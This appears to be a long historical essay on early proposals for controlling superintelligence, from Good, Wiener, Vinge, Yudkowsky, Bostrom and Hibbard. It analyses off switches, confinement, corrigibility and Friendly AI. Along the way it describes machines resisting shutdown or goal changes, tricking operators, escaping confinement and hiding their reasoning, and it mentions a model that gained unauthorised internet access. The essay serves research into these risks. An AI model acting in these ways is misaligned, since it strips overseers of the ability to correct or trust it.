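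Wiener assumed that people have a purpose they really desire, which they can compare with the one they give the machine. Marvin Minsky questioned this in a 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Minsky thought that people's goals are themselves ambiguous, even though people like to think that they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. There may therefore be no exact purpose to give the machine.

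Minsky advised people never to give up responsibility for understanding how their wishes will be carried out, because the more freedom they give a servant to choose the means, the more they risk accidents. This is sound advice for dealing with a builder or a lawyer, but it is hard to follow with a superintelligence, whose main use would be to find means that no person could have thought of. Minsky saw the greatest risk in programs that improve themselves. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid the effort of clarifying their own desires, and the slightest careless design mistake could lead such a program to put its own goals ahead of theirs.

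### One machine for the United Nations

Even if a machine has the right aim, the question of who should control it remains. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short chapter of 1962, Good wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. He wasn't much worried that America and Russia might each build one first. He thought the two machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government.

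That merger is hard to reconcile with control by the United Nations. If two machines on opposite sides of the Cold War can decide to unite, no government controls either of them. A single machine would also have no equal to oppose it, whereas Dung's suggestion that aligned machines might restrain the others requires several.

Good expected the oracle mostly to give political and economic advice, while people gave orders to the robots that did the physical work. But he added that the robots' "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, in which case every human order would pass through the system that people were supposed to be restraining.

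He recognised that the machines would have to be "properly motivated". Some people objected that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain, and he answered that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive. That is a good answer to the objection, but the example doesn't help in choosing a safe motive, because a missile flies at its target regardless of who is there.

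Good also considered a selfish machine, which might refuse to design a better one because it did not want to be replaced. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He was trying to keep progress going, and he did not discuss the danger of giving a selfish machine more power.

### A machine docile enough to explain its own control

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that writers who quote the claim usually omit this condition. Good sometimes omitted it too, as in the conclusions of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

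The same paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good did not say what threatened humanity, but Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks he meant nuclear weapons and other problems of the period. (The roboticist Hans Moravec later made a similar case for haste.) The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's statement in 1974, but added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant.

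If human survival depends on the machine, and only the machine can explain how to control it, people have to build it before they know how to control it. The duty of precaution requires them to learn how to control it first.

Good's estimate of the machine's value has the same weakness. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes's contribution to the world at £100 billion or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, although he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, on building one, and he argued that even a minute chance of success would justify the cost. On his figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

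That calculation covers only the money lost if the machine doesn't work, but the uncertain sign concerns what happens if it does. Suppose a working machine brings a gain of V if people keep control of it and a loss of L if they don't. Then, however little the machine costs to build, success is good on average only if the chance of keeping control is greater than L/(V + L). If the loss equals the gain, people need a better than even chance, and if it is nine times as large, they need more than 90%.

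Wiener doubted that a machine could be both very intelligent and docile. He compared it to a slave, whose owner wants him to be clever enough to help but also completely obedient, and thought that many Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. The comparison is not conclusive, because the philosopher had his own purposes before anyone enslaved him, while a machine gets its purposes from its design and training. But the Roman also lost control by relying on advice he couldn't judge, and that could happen with an obedient machine too.

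Even if a docile machine is possible, Good's condition is somewhat circular. A machine that would honestly explain how to control it is already under control in the most important respect. If the machine is not docile, people badly need the explanation but can't trust it. Both kinds of machine might give equally convincing answers, so people can't tell from the answer which kind they have.

One way out of the circle is that docility may be temporary. A machine might be honest now but stop being honest when it redesigns itself. People could ask it for advice in the meantime, much as a man might hand a friend his car keys before he starts drinking. The advice would then be both trustworthy and useful. But people would need some reason other than the machine's own word to believe that it is honest now. Each machine would also have to pass its docility on to the next. If the chance of that is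 99% each time, the chance that docility survives fifty redesigns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

People could also limit themselves to answers they can check. The volunteers who tested Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't have to trust Claude, because independent programs could verify every step. If a machine supplied a method of control with a proof that the method worked, the machine's honesty would matter much less. But while mathematicians know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis claims, nobody has managed to express "this machine will not harm people" in terms that a proof-checking program could use. If a formal version left something out, a dishonest machine could give a correct proof that it met that version and still harm people.

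A machine too weak to deceive anyone might be safer to ask, but it might not know the answer. Comparing answers from several machines would help if the machines could not coordinate, but Good himself expected the American and Russian machines to join forces at their first meeting.

So people can break the circle only if they have an independent reason to trust the machine or a test they can apply without its help. If Barrat is right that Good believed people would not know how to control the machine until it told them, Good's condition is closer to a hope than to a precaution.

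In 1982 Good suggested a similar approach to ethics. Philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and he wrote, in a passage lukeprog quotes, that one possibility was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them. He said only that this approach could not be ruled out. It is harder to defend than asking about control, because nobody can check a theory of ethics the way they can check a proof. If the machine's theory shocked people, they would have to decide whether it understood ethics better than they did or was mistaken.

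His other plan of 1982 was to teach the machine ethics before relying on it. The machine would study many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and work out one or more consistent theories detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. Nobody would have to write a complete set of rules, as Asimov's robot makers did, or state exactly what people want, which Minsky thought they could not do. Present-day training on human writing, followed by rewards for behaviour that people approve of, is similar.

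This is the most promising of Good's proposals, but it has several weaknesses. The examples record what people approved of, and many respectable people once approved of slavery. Theories that agree about every example can still disagree about a new case, and a superintelligence would create many new cases. Finally, like the swindler who understands his victims, the machine might learn what people call ethical without caring about it.

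### Switching it off

If the machine turned out to have bad aims, people might cut the power. Alan Turing mentioned this idea in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his remark that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing did not rely on the switch, and in the same year he wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

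By 1970 Good thought the off switch was not such a simple safeguard. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he imagined how a machine might get around it. The machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest that they be well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

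The early steps in this story are recommendations that a reasonable employer might accept, and the machine uses no force while someone is still there to switch it off. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", if possible, as they should with politicians. He had returned to his 1959 proposal, but was now less sure that people could carry it out.

Good's operators lose the switch because the machine outmanoeuvres them, but Wiener described people who keep it and don't know when to use it. He argued that control depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is useless without information about what it is doing. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned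 that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though he was able to stop it throughout that time.

Wiener thought that this was already happening on a small scale. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, draughts programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and he concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' completely effective control. This was true only in a limited sense, since anyone could have unplugged them, but the programmers could no longer foresee or fully understand the moves. In a war or a financial market, a move may cause damage before anyone understands it.

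Wiener's remedy was for people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. This is more demanding than an off switch, because performance has to be held back whenever understanding falls behind. He did not propose a rule for enforcing this, but he rejected what he called the "naive assumption" that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers.

### Confinement

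If people cannot rely on the machine's aims or on the switch, they might still confine it by limiting its access to the world so tightly that it cannot do harm. According to lukeprog, a writer named Cade described the main difficulty in 1966. Restricting the data a government gives a machine makes the machine's political and economic decisions less effective, but a government that removes the restrictions has practically surrendered control of the country.

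Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years to the prisoner, he could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at Vinge's ratio the prisoner lives through a year in 31.5 seconds of the masters' time. He could spend ten years planning his escape in a little over five minutes of their time. The table shows how much time he gets at this ratio and at a ratio a thousand times smaller.

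| Masters' time | Prisoner's time, a million times faster | Prisoner's time, a thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 42 days |
| 8-hour shift | 913 years | 11 months |

The factor of a million matches Good's 1962 estimate that future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a nerve cell. A machine built from such components might not think a million times as fast as a person, since it might need many more steps than a brain to reach the same thought. But the argument holds even at a factor of a thousand, which would give the confined machine most of a year to think during one eight-hour shift.

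The slow data link is a greater problem for Vinge's argument. If a master types forty words a minute, a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters receives one word every 17 days and waits almost a year for a twenty-word question. He has plenty of time to think about each word, but he can't learn about his masters any faster than they choose to write. If he needs several attempts to find out what advice they will follow, they control how many he gets. His escape therefore depends more on how well he understands people than on how fast he thinks, and a superintelligence might already have learned much about people from their writings.

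The masters could narrow the link further. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different messages, which leaves little room for a hidden plan or for a cure for cancer. The useful advice that the masters want also gives the prisoner a chance to escape, so tighter confinement makes the machine less dangerous partly by making it less worth building. Its owners will be tempted to loosen the restrictions whenever it proves helpful.

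Despite Vinge's argument, confinement might hold a weaker machine, or give people time to study one before they trust it. But it can fail even with weaker machines. The OpenAI model that gained unauthorised access to the internet in September 2026 was not a superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers later recommended building the first advanced systems inside virtual worlds, in the paper reproduced as *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*. A machine in a virtual world might know less about its keepers than Vinge's prisoner does, but it can still influence the real world if they act on what they learn from it. Chalmers also advised builders to give their machines appropriate values.

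### Good's change of mind

Good did not think he had solved these problems. In 1970 he called for an association to consider the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. That might have been too late, because in 1962 he had guessed that the first such machine would arrive in 1978. Neither the machine nor the association existed by 1980.

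He did not regard extinction as the worst possible outcome either. In 1970 he wrote that if machines that were not conscious took over and humans died out, the result would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He preferred that to a society in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury. The comparison leaves out the good lives that people might otherwise have lived.

When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, it asked him for a short biography. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. In it, Good recalled his statement that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition meant that they could not prevent the machines from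 taking over.

Barrat treats this as a complete reversal, and Good did reverse his view on whether to hurry. But the evidence is a few sentences in a playful document, and Good presented his new view only as a suspicion. His opinion of the people who would build the machine had changed, though he didn't say he had found a new flaw in the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he had expected American and Russian machines to settle their countries' rivalry by merging. By 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would stop people from keeping the machines under control, and a precaution doesn't help if builders skip it to stay ahead.

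## Friendly AI: the precautions of 2001 and why their author withdrew them

Good's precautions were mostly suggestions of a sentence or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher born in 1979, was among the first to work out a detailed design for a superintelligence that would be safe for humans. He later decided that the design did not justify building one. Over about thirty years, he went from wanting superintelligence as soon as possible to arguing that anyone who builds it with present methods will kill everyone.

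### From haste to safety

In 1996, at seventeen, Yudkowsky was writing essays about the "singularity", Vinge's name for the point at which machines smarter than humans make the future impossible to predict. He wanted to reach it quickly. He accepted that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, might wipe out humanity, but he thought that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, nothing could go wrong after that. In a 2008 series of blog posts about his own mistakes, he recalled believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right.

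That belief conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. If it were true, precautions would waste time, and people the machine could have saved would die each day it was delayed.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief gradually. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and began working on how to give a machine good goals. The main result was a near-book-length study. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond human intelligence. "Friendly" describes the machine's behavior and doesn't imply that it feels friendship.

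He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard might work well at first and then fail completely. He also advised builders to assume that they could not restrain the machine by force. They therefore could not rely on confinement or an off switch, and safety would depend almost entirely on the machine's goals.

Good had hoped to give the machine the right aim once. Yudkowsky expected programmers to get it wrong, so he wanted a machine that could recover from mistakes in its goals, in how it handled those goals, and even in its programmers' philosophy. Ideally, two teams that started with different mistakes would end up with the same Friendly AI.

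### The recommended features

The institute also published guidelines that recommended design features to people developing general AI. One was a goal system with Friendliness as the top goal. Every other goal would be a means to it, and the machine would drop any means that stopped serving it. For example, it would improve itself only because a more capable machine could help people more. It would also have no reason to make itself unfriendly, since it could predict that doing so would lead to unfriendly acts.

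This requires programmers to separate ends from means. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. If a programmer from one faction made "drive on the left" a top goal, no accident statistics could lead the machine to abandon it. If the top goal were instead to prevent accidents, the machine could discover that its programmer was wrong to favor the left.

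A machine that protects its top goal is dangerous if that goal is wrong, so the guidelines recommended that the machine treat its top goals as uncertain. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that has three top goals and is sure of all of them. When its programmers want to delete the third, it stops them, because otherwise its future self would pursue only two of its three present goals. A machine that regards its goals as guesses about what is truly Friendly can accept the deletion as new information, as a driver who wants to get home accepts the news that a road is closed.

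The machine would also need to trace where its guesses came from. It would study why its programmers held their moral beliefs, down to general ideas such as the equal worth of people, so that it could correct a belief that conflicted with the reasons behind it. Yudkowsky called the most ambitious version "causal validity semantics". The machine would model how people had built it and treat its code as the work of fallible programmers who had meant to write something better. If it found that a typing error had produced one of its goals, it would reject the goal.

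Under the guidelines, the AI should also not trust its own reasoning too much. It should model its own fallibility, which involves knowing which actions need checking and looking far enough ahead to see what they might cause. The guidelines recommended injunctions for the most dangerous kinds of action. An injunction would forbid an act, such as hiding thoughts from the programmers, even when the AI's calculations favoured it. This can be reasonable if the AI is more likely to have miscalculated than to have found a real exception. Suppose an immature AI thinks deception is justified in a thousand cases and is right in ten. A rule against deception gives the correct answer in the other 990, although the ten exceptions could matter if they were important enough.

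The last recommendation was a "controlled ascent". If the machine begins to improve itself very quickly, it holds off at its programmers' request while they catch up. The faster it improves, the larger the share of development spent waiting. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the eleventh takes less than nine hours. If people need six months to check each generation, almost all of the development time is by then spent waiting, and a builder with rivals will be tempted to shorten the checks. A controlled ascent also depends on the machine being willing to wait, so it does not restrain one that already has a reason to escape its programmers.

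These features fall due at different times. The table follows the summary on the Alignment Forum's wiki, Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI*.

| Before the machine can do this | Its builders need to have this in place |
|---|---|
| Resist changes to its top goals, or form the idea of protecting them | Top goals that it treats as uncertain |
| Make decisions that depend on where its idea of Friendliness comes from | Knowledge of the reasons behind its programmers' moral beliefs |
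| Doubt its whole moral outlook in a way that could do harm | A model of how and why people built it |
| Show any real general intelligence | All of these, well understood and tested |
| Improve itself in a sudden leap | The ability to keep discovering what is Friendly and to repair its own design, with a controlled ascent as a safeguard |

Builders have to install the means of correcting the machine before it can refuse them. The schedule is stricter than it looks, because builders must recognise each stage before the machine reaches it. They might not notice that a machine has formed the idea of protecting its goals until it acts on that idea. The schedule's last condition applies as soon as a sudden leap is even remotely possible, so uncertainty about an intelligence explosion is a reason to finish the work early.

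### What happens to a wrong top goal

To show how the features should work together, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells his machine to love its mommy and daddy. The machine takes this as an instruction to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and he protests that he meant something else.

In the simplest design, the machine is certain of its goal, which is to make copies of its programmer. When he tries to change the goal, it points out that this would lead to fewer copies of him, and carries on. He then tries again with a machine whose highest goal is that he should be satisfied with its goals. It listens to him, works out that rewiring his brain would satisfy him most, and sets about doing so.

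A third machine understands that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane version of the programmer wants. It takes his protest as a sign that he knows better now than when he gave the instruction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking.

Only the fourth machine catches the error in time. It treats its goals as uncertain, has some injunctions, and has practised on similar cases. Before acting, it considers that it has been wrong about its goals in the past and that asking would take only ten seconds, so it asks. The horrified programmer explains what he meant.

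A rough calculation shows how little doubt would justify the machine in asking before it acts. A ten-second delay for each of the six billion people alive at the time adds up to about 1,900 years. Killing the 64 million inhabitants of the Midwest, who had an average of forty years left to live, would destroy about 2.6 billion years of life. Even if the delay were a complete waste of everyone's time, asking would be worthwhile if the machine saw a one-in-a-million chance that it had misunderstood.

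But the calculation assumes that the machine values the lives of people in the Midwest. If it valued only copies of its programmer, their deaths would not matter to it, and it would not ask, however cautious it was about that goal. Yudkowsky's fourth machine asks because it already suspects that he would object to the destruction. He admitted that the design needs some correct moral content to start with, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

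The machine also has to treat a protest as evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that a goal is right, and it estimates that programmers protest 80% of the time when a goal is wrong and 2% when it is right. After a protest, the probability that the goal is right falls to about 18%, and the machine should accept the correction. If it estimates that they are equally likely to protest either way, its confidence stays at 90%. A mistake in this part of the design could therefore disable the mechanism meant to catch mistakes.

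Yudkowsky tried to deal with this problem in June 2002, in a message to the mailing list SL4. *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents an imaginary conversation between a programmer and a machine called Aileen. The programmer tells her that if her plans horrify the people who built her, she is probably wrong, even if her reasoning seems to leave no room for error. Aileen answers that in such a case her foundations would override this advice. She says she can help prepare safeguards in advance, but cannot promise to act correctly.

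He suggests that she give every statement some chance of being false. She replies that this helps only a little, because general doubt is as much a reason to doubt the programmers as to doubt herself. He then argues that if she wrongly gives in to them, someone can probably repair the mistake later, but if she wrongly defies them, probably nobody can. Aileen accepts this.

The argument holds as long as giving in is reversible. But Aileen also concludes, with the programmer's approval, that if the programmers try to make her agree by contradicting what they told her earlier about recognising mistakes, they are more likely to be the ones who are wrong. This rule would protect her against programmers who had become dishonest, but it would also make her suspicious of honest ones who had discovered an error in their instructions, since they could correct it only by contradicting themselves. The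 programmer also tells her to assume, until she has had more practice, that a horrified programmer means something is missing from her design. The two rules can conflict, and the conversation doesn't settle which should take priority.

Aileen is also unusually easy to teach, because Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the conversation. The dialogue shows what he wanted the machine to understand but gives no evidence that anybody could build one that did. He warned that a team having such a conversation with a real machine would be in serious trouble, because the team should have finished this teaching much earlier. He recommended testing a copy of the machine until it failed, on computers used for nothing else, and then teaching the original whatever would have prevented the failure. Still, he felt "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable. He could think of no error in it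 that the machine would not recognise as one.

Aileen says openly that she might not be able to comply. A real machine with the wrong goals might hide them until it became superintelligent, a danger Yudkowsky had seen in 2001. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would record every input with exact timing, so that people could reconstruct the machine's state at any past moment. If it had ever formed the intention to hide its thoughts, they could search for that moment for as long as they liked and with better tools each year, so the machine would have to hide the intention from future tools as well as existing ones.

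A complete check would need as much computing as the machine had used since its creation, and the search tools would have to be made without its help. Yudkowsky thought only very rich projects could afford this and did not expect his institute to be one of them. As a less demanding substitute, he suggested keeping a permanent record of the machine's thoughts in a form people could read. This would work only if the machine's intention to hide something appeared in the record, in recognisable form, before it began hiding. Many present-day models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which gives their builders a similar record. The unnamed sources who say that some advanced models conceal their reasoning are describing a failure of Yudkowsky's condition.

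Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist who favoured public regulation and had a rival proposal for the machine's goals, raised a different objection. Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the guidelines did not rigorously define "valid", "good" or "mistaken", so programmers or the machine itself would have to decide what they meant. He expected rich corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines, and thought they would choose meanings that suited them.

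Yudkowsky answered that the design would reach the same result whatever its programmers believed at first. But Hibbard pointed out that the machine could work out the full definition of Friendliness only after it had become superintelligent and understood most of humanity extremely well. Until then it would follow its programmers' approximation, so its safety would depend on who they were and what they wanted.

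In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised this part of the theory. The machine would now aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This gives the programmers less influence over the final goal, although they would still have to build a machine that pursued it.

### The retraction

By then Yudkowsky had given up the plan behind *Creating Friendly AI*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the change to late 2002, only months after he had called the design structurally inescapable. Once he understood what very powerful optimisation would do, he realised that his 1997 proposals would have destroyed the world, if they were coherent enough to do anything.

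He refused to take comfort in never having written the code, because he had fully intended to write and run it. But he also thought it would be vain to say he had almost destroyed the world, since he had been far too incompetent to come close.

He withdrew the claim that the features he proposed in 2001 justified going ahead. He did not refute them one by one, and some may still be good ideas. He wrote that for six years he had learned new things without letting them change his plans. Even after he took up Friendly AI, failure never seemed real to him, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt knows about car accidents but doesn't really believe he could have one.

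He had also made careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that they were worthless, because people who do not know how such a machine works cannot estimate how much their ignorance will harm them, however good their reasons to hurry.

Another mistake was to judge his project against its rivals rather than against the difficulty of the problem. In 2001, in a passage Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky argued that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. In 2008 he wrote that even the best available project could kill everyone.

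His stricter standard was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In the message of June 2002, he had already refused to go ahead if he knew of a flaw or had a concrete reason to expect one. If he only suspected unknown flaws, he would weigh the chance that they existed against the chance that he would find them in time. The new standard required him to show that there was no danger before he started, which moved the burden of proof onto the builder, where Häggström also puts it.

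Yudkowsky's new standard is stricter than the duty of precaution, which allows acceptable risks. A commenter on the post objected that the same reasoning could have delayed the water wheel. The answer, as with vaccines and trains, is to apply the standard only where the danger is credible. But a builder could reasonably ask how much evidence would count as knowing positively, and Yudkowsky did not say.

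People who follow the standard also risk losing respect, because researchers and investors respect people who have code, or who at least claim to be ready to write some. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been reluctant to say "I'm not ready", partly because he shared this attitude. A company with thousands of employees and billions of dollars in investment would presumably find it much harder to say.

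In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the work on Friendliness to be small compared with the effort of creating AI. But in the comments on his retraction, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, doubted that such a cautious project could finish first, Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". If he was right, builders can't complete a capable machine and then add good goals as a separate part.

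### Two ways to fail

In a book chapter of the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that an attempt at Friendly AI might fail technically or philosophically. A technical failure occurs when the machine doesn't work as its builders think it does. A philosophical failure occurs when they have chosen the wrong thing to build, so that it would help nobody even if it worked perfectly.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on their pictures but failed completely on new ones. The original photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He noted that the story might be a legend, but he thought failures of this type were a serious practical problem. A machine that learns Friendliness from examples could pass every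 test its builders think of and still have learned something else.

His example of philosophical failure was communism. Many of its early supporters were sincere idealists who were wrong about how people would live under it. If they had made communism a machine's final goal, the machine might have established it perfectly and then kept it in place even after everyone could see the results. They would have made the same mistake as the programmer who writes "drive on the left" instead of "prevent accidents".

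Technical and philosophical failures need different precautions. Better tests, and tools for seeing what a machine has learned, can reveal only technical failures. In a philosophical failure, the machine is doing exactly what its builders asked, so the builders have to question their own values. Both can happen at once, and the design of 2001 tried to protect against both by letting the machine correct its programmers' errors. But the correcting mechanism can also have technical failures, since a machine that has learned the wrong idea of a "mistake" will correct the wrong things.

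In 2015, Yudkowsky returned to this mechanism with Nate Soares, who later became president of the institute, and two other colleagues. They studied how to design a machine that would accept correction, a property they called corrigibility. One approach was to adjust the machine's goals so that it would gain nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. They found that such a machine might not keep its off switch working or give one to any new machine it built. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. The problem Yudkowsky had tentatively felt ready to call solved in 2002 was still unsolved, even in theory.

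### "If anyone builds it"

Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, every human will die. They think no precaution available with present methods is adequate, though they don't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. They call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. In 2001 Yudkowsky had advised against both regulation and relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous.

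The argument depends largely on how companies now make AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined programmers who would write a goal into a machine and attach a probability to it. Engineers today instead choose a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces the outputs they want, and they cannot read the model's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grow such systems rather than craft them.

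Most of the guidelines therefore have nothing to apply to. Nobody can put Friendliness at the top of a goal system without knowing where the goals are or whether the model has a goal system. Developers can train a model to say that its goals might be wrong, or to ask before it does something drastic, and this may well be useful. But they then know only how it behaves in situations like those in its training, and Yudkowsky wanted to know more than that about his machine in 2001. He warned even then that faster computers would help people with less understanding to build AI by brute force, but would help them much less to make it Friendly.

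Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show how training can produce unexpected goals. Human ancestors who enjoyed sweet food got more energy and left more descendants. Those descendants kept the taste and invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Someone watching people eat fruit 50,000 years ago would have had little reason to expect this. In the same way, a model trained to help people might end up with a goal that only resembled helping them, and once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal more fully without any people. Its builders would also have to get its goals right before it became that powerful, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to launching a space probe that nobody can reach for repairs.

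Some reviewers rejected the whole subject. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found the book readable but its argument fatally flawed, and thought people should work on science fact instead of science fiction. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill takes the risk from AI seriously but thinks the book overstates it. He objects that evolution is a poor analogy for AI development. Evolution had no intentions and could not test its products in advance, while developers can place a model in thousands of artificial situations, look for the start of a bad goal and retrain it. These advantages make the sweetener example much weaker as a prediction. They help less if the model can recognise a test. Developers also need to know which goals to look for, and the researchers in the tank example did not think to check whether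 the weather was affecting their results.

MacAskill also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating any misalignment as catastrophic. A machine whose goals differ slightly from those its builders intended could still prefer cooperation to conflict. Yudkowsky had considered a version of this in a 2001 footnote, in which a rogue machine offers to cause no trouble if people promise to make it a citizen later. He noted that the bargain depends on the machine's chance of winning a fight and on how much it values a small share of the world's resources compared with all of them.

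Suppose people offer a misaligned superintelligence 1% of all resources in return for not trying to take everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept only if its chance of winning everything is below 1%. If the value grows only with the square root of the amount, 1% of the resources is worth a tenth as much as the whole, and it will accept at any chance below 10%. Misalignment therefore need not be lethal, particularly if the machine values each further gain less. But a superintelligence might be almost sure of winning, in which case it would reject any such offer.

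Yudkowsky's earlier case had relied on a very rapid intelligence explosion. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that he and Soares still needed something like it to support the book's claim that builders get only one attempt, but did little to defend it. If capability grows gradually, researchers can study misalignment in one generation of models and use what they learn on the next.

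This is a serious gap in the argument that death is certain, and readers who expect gradual progress have good reason to put the risk well below what the title implies. The gap does less to weaken the claim that no available precaution is adequate, because builders still cannot show that what they learn from weaker models will hold for much stronger ones.

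## Other early proposals: friendly goals, public regulation, review boards and refusal to build

While Yudkowsky was developing and then abandoning his design, other people proposed precautions. Some looked for a goal that would make the machine safe, and others wanted an authority to supervise its builders. Neither approach is enough alone, because an authority needs to know what makes a machine safe, and a safe goal protects nobody if builders are free to ignore it.

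### A friendly top goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that a superintelligence's designers would choose its initial motivation. He thought humanity's whole future might depend on their choice, because the first superintelligence might have no rival and could stop anyone from interfering with its top goal.

He therefore recommended friendliness as the top goal, as Yudkowsky had two years earlier. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. The exact shares might not matter much, because a superintelligence could produce so much that even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life. He was more worried that builders would make the machine serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it.

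Bostrom also argued that a machine with a friendly goal would keep it, just as a friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. A machine whose goal is X judges every option by how much X would result, including the option of changing its goal to Y. Changing would probably produce less X, so the machine keeps its goal.

He limited this argument to machines with a definite top goal. People often don't have one, but he advised builders to give a superintelligence a more explicit goal structure. Builders who train their models, as companies now do, can't follow that advice.

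A superintelligence with a bad goal would resist any change to it for the same reason that a friendly one would. Bostrom's example is one whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The designers' first choice of goal therefore matters enormously, but the argument doesn't help them make it. The philosopher Colin Allen made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). In a reply printed with it, he compared its warnings to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but of no practical use.

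Bostrom wanted builders to proceed "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected someone to build superintelligence eventually, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it comes first, and superintelligence has a 30% chance regardless of when it comes. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. But if the extra years reduce the risk from superintelligence to 20%, the chance after waiting is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so waiting is better. Proceeding with great care can therefore conflict with proceeding as soon as possible, because care may take a long time.

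### Machines rewarded by human happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected Asimov's laws because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition permanently into more powerful machines, as the reward that guides their learning. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and count it as part of the reward.

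Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took a mother's love for each of her children as his model for the machine. He also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own, because people would not understand their thoughts well enough to sort out a conflict. In return, people would have to accept responsibility for the machines' happiness.

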